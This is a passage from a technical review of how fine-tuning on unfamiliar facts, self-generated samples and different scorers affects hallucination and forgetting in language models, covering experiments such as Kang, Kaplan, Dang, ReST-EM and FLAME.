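| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls under some prompts and not others, made the best training data. Training on them improved recall of other such facts and barely reduced recall of well-known ones. Perhaps a fact that the model always recalls gives it little practice at retrieval. Kaplan and colleagues later found a related effect in a different model, where training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16% to about 5%.

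Training on MaybeKnown facts still causes some forgetting. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on MaybeKnown facts alone and then reclassified all the facts. In Qwen2-7B, 31% of WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of Unknown facts moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, though none of them had been in the training data. About 21% of HighlyKnown facts moved down. For LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 43%, 8% and 14%. The test uses random prompts and samples, so some facts change class whenever it is repeated. Li and colleagues retested the original models and concluded that chance explained only part of the movement.

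The researchers then trained the model a second time on the facts that had become MaybeKnown, mixing in a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones to keep the model from forgetting them. Developers could use this approach to expand the training set gradually. It would do little for a fact like Benedict's location, since nearly all Unknown facts stayed Unknown.

### Answers to unfamiliar questions

All of these results measure accuracy, mostly on questions that some version of the model could answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it has little or no relevant knowledge. Their hypothesis is that training teaches it a single "blind guess", which it then falls back on for any unfamiliar question. The blind guess is the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the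 unfamiliar training examples when the model must use the same distribution for every question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$: an answer in SFT or a reward function in RL. For SFT, the blind guess is simply the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. This is the average from the earlier derivation, taken over all the questions that the model cannot tell apart.

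Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B and repeated some of the tests on Mistral 7B. One experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each letter. When half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C, the predictions approached 50% for each of those two letters, whatever the right answer was. The answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly in both cases, and the model still favoured the right answer on familiar test questions.

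They also trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it was wrong more often as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third, a control, was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, which is the failure we would expect from the earlier example of a writer with independent gaps.

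In RL, the rewards determine how a model responds when it does not know the answer. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, while abstaining scored −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. Guessing at random among four options scores an average of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$, so a model with no knowledge should guess when abstaining scores −3 and abstain when it scores 0. The trained models did as predicted on both MMLU and TriviaQA, which supports Goldberg's advice to score abstaining above an error.

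These experiments show that the labels or rewards on unfamiliar examples control how models respond to unfamiliar questions. They don't show how much guessing results from training on unknown answers, because none of the TriviaQA models trained on familiar questions alone, and such a model might have guessed just as often. The definition of "unfamiliar" was also fairly loose. On MMLU it covered any question where the original model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, which included many questions the model would have answered correctly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best describes wholly unfamiliar questions and explains less about partly familiar ones.

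### Reward models guess too

A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, and it can be given claims it cannot check. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. Half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The reward model learned to predict that any answer to an unfamiliar question was correct if all the training answers to such questions had been correct, and wrong if they had all been wrong.

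In RL, if a reward model rejects a true but obscure claim, the language model learns to leave it out, but if the reward model approves a false claim, the language model learns to invent more like it. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted reward models that give low scores to claims they can't check.

They did this by changing the source of the reward model's training answers. A standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which could include true facts that Llama 2 7B had no way to verify. A "conservative" reward model was built from Llama 2 7B and learned from that model's own answers. On unfamiliar topics those answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores. An automated fact-checker, FActScore, supplied the labels for both reward models, with each true fact adding 2 points and each false one subtracting 3.

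On biographies and on plots of films and books, RL with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false facts than RL with the standard one, and about as many true facts. It also produced fewer false facts than SFT on human-written texts. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with conservative rewards described a series of short films featuring puppets. However, the latter model's answers became shorter and vaguer as topics became less familiar.

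The source of the text matters even though the reward model does not learn to copy it. The model's own samples are useful because the reward model has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote them. True but obscure statements from an outside writer would train the reward model to give high scores to claims it can't evaluate.

### Overconfidence that appears with knowledge

Even before fine-tuning, a model can become overconfident about things it has never seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Early in training, the model learned how common each value was in the population. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time before it began to learn which values belonged to which person.

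They also tested the model on people who appeared nowhere in the training data. By the averaging result, the best prediction for these people was to give each value a probability equal to its population rate. The model did roughly this during the flat period. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on unseen people rose above that baseline because it put too much probability on particular wrong values. Its token probabilities were therefore overconfident, unlike those of the perfect imitator in the earlier example, which were calibrated even though its text sounded confident.

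The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people it knew, so its probabilities contained some information about what it had learned. This fits Schulman's guess that models have an internal signal of whether they know an answer.

Zucchet and colleagues then took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Larger sets of new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the eventual loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop. The collapse did not occur when they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training data, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

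### What spreads the errors

The early experiments mixed known and unknown facts of every kind, so they could not show whether the distribution of the unknown facts matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about 1,000 of those and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never seen, supplied the unknown facts.

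When all the training questions about birth years concerned unknown people, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most 3.2 points. The proportion of unknown facts within one kind of question mattered more than the proportion in the whole training set. Replacing a few known birth years with unknown ones did little harm as long as many known ones remained. When the training set had no known birth years, even a few unknown ones caused a large fall in accuracy.

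Learned guessing would explain this result well. If the model knows none of the answers to the birth-year questions in training, training doesn't reinforce recalling birth years. But training on known examples might also preserve old facts by giving the model practice on similar ones, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Dang and colleagues found that the errors spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. One of their training tasks asked whether a person's birth year was an odd number. One variant asked whether the year was even, which changed the meaning but kept most of the words. Another asked whether the year could "be classified under the category of odd values", which kept the meaning but changed the words. Across 12 tasks, training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on the same task by 25.6%. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with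 similar words and a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning and different words.

KnownPatch, a method that trains the model on unknown facts first and a small number of known facts at the end, easily repaired much of the damage. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in random order helped much less. KnownPatch also worked for kinds of questions that the final known facts did not cover, which suggests that the model still had the facts but had become worse at retrieving them.

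Dang and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. As their models learned unknown facts, they attended less to the person's name in the question, and accuracy fell too. Penalising changes to the attention layers' output reduced errors on the kinds of question that had unknown training facts. Zucchet and colleagues instead blame the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store many of a model's facts. Attention hardly changed in their models during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same rapid forgetting. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Dang and colleagues taught a pretrained model to answer questions, while Zucchet and colleagues trained theirs on biographies throughout, and learning a new task may disturb attention more.

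Dang and colleagues' main results also held on real facts from EntityQuestions. Making every training question of one kind unknown to the model lowered accuracy by 37% on that kind, 3% on the other kinds in the training set and 7% on a broader test.

### Guessing, capacity or interference

To find out why models forget, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first epoch or two, the model learned to answer in the right format, and accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower when the training set included unknown facts than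 when it contained only known facts.

They compare three explanations for the fall:

- Learned guessing: each unknown fact rewards the model for answering without knowledge, so unknown facts should do similar harm whatever their subjects are called.
- Limited capacity: new facts push out old ones when storage runs short, so the harm should depend on how many there are.
- Interference: the model stores similar subjects in overlapping ways, so the harm should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

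To separate these, they taught the model about invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training method were the same for both. The model learned all the new facts in every case, even when there were a million.

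Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random codes made almost no difference. The losses were still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for random identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues also made partly random names and used cosine similarity to compare the original model's representations of them with those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

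| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the explanation, since a million random identifiers need storage too. It is also evidence against a habit of guessing on every question, but weaker evidence against a narrower habit. A model could learn to guess in response to anything that looks like a place name, and a random identifier looks like nothing else the model will meet. The effect of shared wording that Dang and colleagues found would fit this narrower habit as well as it fits interference. The interference account also has to explain why learning about locations made PaLM 2-S worse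 at naming founders. That effect was smaller, as one would expect if those subjects overlap less, but the invented-places test covered only one kind of question.

These results do not refute Kang and colleagues' findings, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only how much a model forgets facts, while Kang and colleagues studied how a model responds to questions it never knew the answer to. To connect the two results, one could train models on name-like and random places, ask them about places that don't exist, and count how often they abstain.

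### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, which is the vector the model uses to represent it, and each answer has an output direction. The memory links keys to directions, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Because keys overlap, writing a new fact under one key also changes what the model reads from similar ones. If the model takes one small training step on "Bergadena is in Greece", its score for an answer $y$ to the question about Milan changes by

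$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ is an answer's output direction, $\bar u$ is the average direction under the model's current prediction, and $k$ is a key. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way. The first factor is positive for Greece, so Greece's score as an answer to the question about Milan rises in proportion to the similarity of the two keys. Training on many new facts produces many such small changes, and the model forgets Milan's country when another country's score exceeds Italy's.

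The model should first lose facts for which it only narrowly favors the right answer. This fits the finding that performance fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown ones, from the levels before fine-tuning. There are also signs of interference inside the model, whose representations of real places changed by about 11% when it learned name-like places but only about 5% when it learned random identifiers.

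The formula treats the keys as fixed, although they move during training, and its full derivation assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, although many places share a country. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even those predictions can be wrong when calculated from the measured similarities. In the theory, total interference grows with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old ones. A million random identifiers would give about $10^6 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$, and ten thousand name-like places about $10^4 \times 0.71^2 \approx 5{,}000$. The identifiers should have done more harm, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. Cosine similarity probably includes a component that almost any two names share and that causes no confusion.

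### Limiting the damage

If the new facts are not useful, a developer can prevent the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the attention layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to answer in the right format, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts and forgot very little. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the parameters in the attention layers still caused forgetting, and the method worked only when they trained a single part of each attention layer. Across all the variants they tried on the small model, forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, whichever parameters they trained.

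Snapshot regularisation allows the model to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues, who call it self-distillation, first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{snapshot}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The penalty compares the two models' predictions for each token of the training text, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The text still comes from the demonstrations. The model generates no samples, and its own predictions serve only as a reference for the penalty.

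| Method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Snapshot regularisation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT on known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Penalizing changes to the parameters helped much less than penalizing changes to the predictions. According to the memory account, this is because a penalty on parameters restrains every change equally, including harmless ones, while a penalty on predictions acts directly on the scores of competing answers. Kaplan and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by constraining only the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the snapshot, but constraining 76 random tokens did not help.

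When the penalty used a snapshot from before any fine-tuning, the model learned more slowly because the snapshot had not yet learned the format. Later snapshots had already begun to forget. A stronger penalty preserved more old facts, but the model needed more epochs to learn the new ones. There is no obvious reason why the method would reduce guessing on unfamiliar questions, since it keeps the model close to a copy that has learned to always answer.

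Lists of short facts are unusual training data, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's instruction-following dataset. They used another language model to find facts in the examples and wrote short questions about them. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 229 questions that it had originally answered reliably. With ordinary SFT, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth epoch. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with snapshot regularisation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A language model judge preferred the SFT model's answers to the reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for snapshot regularisation, 47.2% for attention-only training and about 39% for the original model.

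The harm in this more realistic setting was modest: ordinary SFT ended with factual accuracy 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below where it started, and one question is worth about 0.4 points. The judge's preferences also varied by 1 or 2 points between runs, so the small advantage of snapshot regularisation over SFT may be noise. Stopping after three epochs would have avoided the fall in factual accuracy, much as early stopping did for PaLM 2-S.

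## How training on a model's own samples works

In most of the experiments described so far, the training answers came from outside the model. To train on the model's own answers, developers usually run a loop of sampling, scoring and SFT, which Lambert calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. The loop has four steps:

1. Take a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier SFT stage, and sample $n$ answers to each. Developers commonly use 10 to 30 answers per prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
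2. Score every answer.
3. Keep some of the answers and discard the rest.
4. Train on the kept answers with the ordinary SFT loss, then either stop or repeat the loop with the new model.

The rule in step 3 affects which prompts end up in the training data. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt covers all five prompts, including one whose best answer scores only 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall drops that prompt and includes another prompt twice. Lambert also suggests training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen answers. If the model trained on high-scoring answers does no better than this second model, selecting answers by score isn't helping.

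When the score is simply pass or fail, the kept answers to a question $x$ follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{keep}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p(x)},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a passing answer and 0 otherwise, and $p(x)$ is the model's chance of passing. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive this target from expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. It is the model's own distribution with the failing answers removed. Passing answers keep their relative probabilities.

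### One round and many rounds

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next set. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

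This loop stops improving the model when it can't solve any more of the training questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and had it write reasoning that led there. They then removed the answer from the training prompt. Seeing the answer may help the model find valid reasoning on a maths problem, but on the Benedict question the model would probably invent a justification for "Hubbard County".

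Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a single round with many more samples. They fine-tuned models on human solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then sampled 100 solutions per problem. They discarded solutions that had a wrong answer or calculation or repeated the same equations, and added the rest to the human data. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA-7B but did not improve for LLaMA-33B. The larger model solved each training problem in about 89 of its 100 samples, but those correct solutions used fewer than three distinct sets of equations.

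Other developers use a reward model to pick the best answer, so they don't need an answer key. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the current model writes several answers to each prompt, the developer trains it on the highest-scoring one, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four.

Meta used the same idea for its chat models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. At first, each version was trained only on the best samples from the version before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, so the smaller models were trained on a stronger model's answers and faced the problem of unknown facts described earlier.

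Singh and colleagues used problems with checkable answers. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions per maths problem or 64 per coding problem and keeps at most ten correct ones for each, so that easy problems don't dominate the data.

| Method | Samples per prompt | Answers kept | Model trained in each round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, and another with a hint if the first is wrong | Those with the right final answer | Original | Until accuracy levels off |
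| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan) | 100 | Right answers with distinct equations | Original | One |
| RAFT | Several | The highest-scoring one | Current | Until the reward levels off |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to ten right ones | Original | A few |

Repeating the cycle of sampling and training can work better than sampling more solutions in a single round. With PaLM 2-L, Singh and colleagues reached 41.0% on a maths test after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions. On coding problems, a second round lowered test accuracy, probably because the model overfitted a training set of only 2,342 problems.

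With a pass-or-fail score, a second round of training would add nothing on questions the model had already learned perfectly, since all its answers would pass. Any gain must come from questions it has only just become able to solve or has learned imperfectly. With a graded score, every round can raise the model's scores further. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the best of $n$ samples from a best-of-$n$ distribution is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ samples from the original. If the model learned the best-of-16 distribution perfectly in each round, three rounds would therefore match the best of 4,096 samples from the original model.

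Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and generates $n$ answers for each question. BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, trains the model to produce the same distribution with a single answer. SFT on the winning answers does this by minimising the forward KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution. Sessa and colleagues add a reverse KL term, which they estimate from the current model's samples, much as in RL. In a summarisation experiment with $n = 8$, training with both terms brought the forward and reverse divergences close to zero and achieved higher rewards than the forward term alone.

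Developers now often combine these methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a training report for a model that handles images and physical tasks, describes one such process. After a first stage of RL, the model writes four reasoning traces for each question in a large set. The developers train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on a selection of these traces and then run a second stage of RL.

The term "rejection sampling" can also refer to training a model on another model's answers. *Marathoner* (2026) used rejection sampling to select 40,820 successful attempts by Kimi K3, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. This report classes those attempts as demonstrations. *MintAct* (2026) is an intermediate case. It used RL to turn one model into several specialists, then trained a single model on their successful attempts.

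### Negative weights in reinforcement learning

The loop discards bad answers, whereas RL also trains on them, with a negative weight. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If eight are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

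The negative weights may matter less than they seem to. Probabilities add up to one, so raising a right answer lowers the others anyway. For samples from the current model, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The subtraction mainly reduces noise, but with stored answers from an earlier model, the negative weights can also change the average update.

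Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, simplified GRPO by removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They gave a reward of 1 to correct answers below a length limit and 0 to everything else. They showed that the method then reduces to SFT on newly sampled answers from the model that are correct and within the limit. On five maths benchmarks, it cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

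### How much selection can change

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 16 samples, this is about 15% for $p = 0.01$ and 56% for $p = 0.05$. The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. Greedy decoding breaks the first assumption, because the model gives the same answer every time. Also, $p$ must be the value for the individual question, not the average across questions. A model with an average accuracy of 5% might always answer one question in twenty correctly and never get the others right. It would then solve 5% of the questions however many samples it wrote.

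For best-of-n with a graded score, researchers often measure the distance from the original model with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for $n = 16$ and only 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The proof assumes independent samples from the original model, a finite number of possible answers, and no ties in the scores.

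The bound is close to exact when every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long free-form text, but it can be very loose for short answers. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Even with unlimited samples, selection can only double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For a question with $p = 0.05$, a pass-or-fail score and ties broken at random, the divergence is about 1.01 at $n = 16$ and never exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

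These figures describe the selected answers. SFT on those answers may change the model by a smaller or larger amount than this, depending on how long training lasts and how well the model fits the data.

The pass-or-fail filter's target $\pi_{\text{keep}}$ differs from the original model by exactly $-\ln p$, which is 0.05 nats when the model is right 95% of the time and 3.0 nats when it is right 5% of the time. The target is therefore furthest from the original model on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly.

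### When the right answer is a lucky guess

The model in the earlier example knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has twenty equally likely guesses for each of the other 40, so each guess is right with probability $p = 0.05$. If it samples 16 answers per question, it will produce at least one right answer to about 56% of the questions it doesn't know, or roughly 22 of the 40. An answer key accepts these guesses. The SFT loss treats a lucky "Hubbard County" the same as a demonstration of an unknown fact, so training on either one teaches the model to guess.

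The number of lucky guesses in the training data depends heavily on the selection rule.

| Selection rule, with 16 samples per question | Known answers kept | Lucky guesses kept, on average | Lucky guesses as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every right answer | 960 | 32 | 3% |
| At most ten right answers per question | 600 | 32 | 5% |
| At most two right answers per question | 120 | 30 | 20% |
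| One right answer per question | 60 | 22 | 27% |
| One right answer, if at least half the samples are right | 60 | Almost none | Almost 0% |

If demonstrations covered all 100 questions, 40% of them would contain facts the model doesn't know, so any of these rules reduces the problem. But a limit on answers per question, which developers use to stop easy questions from dominating, mostly removes answers the model knows. ReST-EM uses the ten-answer limit. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), about a model that writes weather reports, uses a limit of two. It also requires the model to have called the right tool, which should make pure guesses less common.

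In this example, requiring at least half the samples to be right reliably excludes questions the model rarely answers correctly. A question with $p = 0.05$ passes about once in three million attempts. But the rule also rejects 72% of questions that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. Some of these would be MaybeKnown facts, which made the best training data in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

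*EmbodiedMind* (2026), about a model for physical tasks, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its developers keep questions that the model sometimes gets right, add a limited number that it always gets right, and drop those it never solves. In the example of 100 questions, the "sometimes right" group would be all lucky guesses. The approach makes more sense for tasks with many steps, where a model that succeeds occasionally probably has some of the skill. For a short factual question with many possible answers, occasional success is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer.

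The half-right rule also fails when guessing is easy. On true-or-false questions, a model that guesses at random will pass it 60% of the time. Consistent guesses are another problem. If a model answers "London" whenever someone asks where an obscure British person was born, all 16 samples will be right for everyone born in London. Counting right answers cannot distinguish this habit from knowledge of the individual people.

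### Why taking the best answer favours guessing

Best-of-n can favour guessing even when the scorer ranks abstention above an error. Suppose that, on an unknown question, the model abstains half the time and otherwise picks one of twenty counties at random. As before, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so a guess averages −0.9 and the model should abstain. But best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring answer, and a right guess beats an abstention. With 16 samples, 33% of the kept answers are lucky guesses and 67% are abstentions, so training makes the model abstain more often. With 64 samples, 80% are lucky guesses, so training makes it guess more often.

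RL uses every answer in the group, so wrong answers can offset right ones. If all 16 answers use the same confident wording and only one names the right county, their GRPO weights add up to zero. The update favours the right county but has no net effect on the wording. SFT on the one right answer would reinforce both the county and the wording.

If one of the 16 answers is an abstention, one is right and 14 are wrong, the abstention's weight depends on how the answers are scored. When an abstention scores the same as an error, it gets a weight of −0.26, and training makes the model slightly less likely to abstain. When errors score −1 and abstentions 0, the abstention gets a weight of about 1.5, and the other 15 answers together have a negative weight.

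A selection rule can't pick an abstention that the model never wrote. If a model abstains 1% of the time on each question, 16 samples per question will include an abstention for only 15% of questions. A developer who wants more abstentions in the data has to write them or change the prompt to elicit them.

### Comparing scorers

Developers mostly rely on four kinds of scorer, and each has characteristic errors.

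| Scorer | What it checks | Common failure | Effect on a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches | Accepts bad reasoning with a right answer; may reject a correct paraphrase | Accepts it |
| Fact checker | Each claim against a reference source | May reject true claims that the source omits; can favour vague answers | Accepts it if the source covers the fact |
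| Reward model | Whether people would probably prefer the answer | Can approve convincing errors | May score it no higher than a wrong guess |
| Agreement across samples | Whether the model's answers match one another | Accepts errors that the model repeats | Usually rejects it |

An answer key reliably checks a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that STaR's hints led to many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also checked each calculation, which catches some of these solutions. Selecting only for correctness may also harm calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often makes calibration much worse.

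A fact checker can assess long answers that have no single right version. Kang and colleagues scored biographies and plots so that a claim was worth including only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. On unfamiliar topics, this rule favours general statements over specific ones because they are more likely to be true.

Reward models can score answers to almost any request, but they are often wrong. Dong and colleagues' reward model agreed with human preferences in 75% of held-out comparisons. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's reward models were less accurate when the two answers were close in quality, and that they rated Meta's model more favourably against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as a judge. Sampling more answers raises the chance that the reward model scores one of them too highly, and Sessa and colleagues warn that this eventually happens if $n$ is too large. *Mellum2 Technical Report*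 (2026) describes a coding model trained with RL without reward models, using only prompts whose answers a program could check.

Checking whether a model's samples agree requires no outside information. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which the model's selected answers agree, to avoid lucky guesses. If a model picks at random from twenty options, four samples will all match only once in 8,000 attempts on average. But a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

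Checking answers against a key would catch the misconception, and checking whether the model's samples agree would catch most of the lucky guesses that match the key. Using both checks is therefore safer than using either alone, if the developer has a key. Together they would still accept "London" for people who happened to be born there.

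## Effects on factual accuracy

If demonstrations teach a model to guess because they contain facts it lacks, adding such facts to the model's own answers should do similar harm. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME*. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people from memory, then wrote them again with retrieved documents in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies for biographies of 183 people without providing documents. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.

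| Llama-2 7B | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore (% true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| No fine-tuning, with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
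| DPO, biographies with documents preferred to those from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, but after SFT, the model trained on them was 2.2 points less accurate than the model trained on biographies written without documents. This gap is small, so some of it may be due to chance.

It was much larger after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. Let $\rho(y)$ be the model's probability for an answer $y$ divided by the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

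$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

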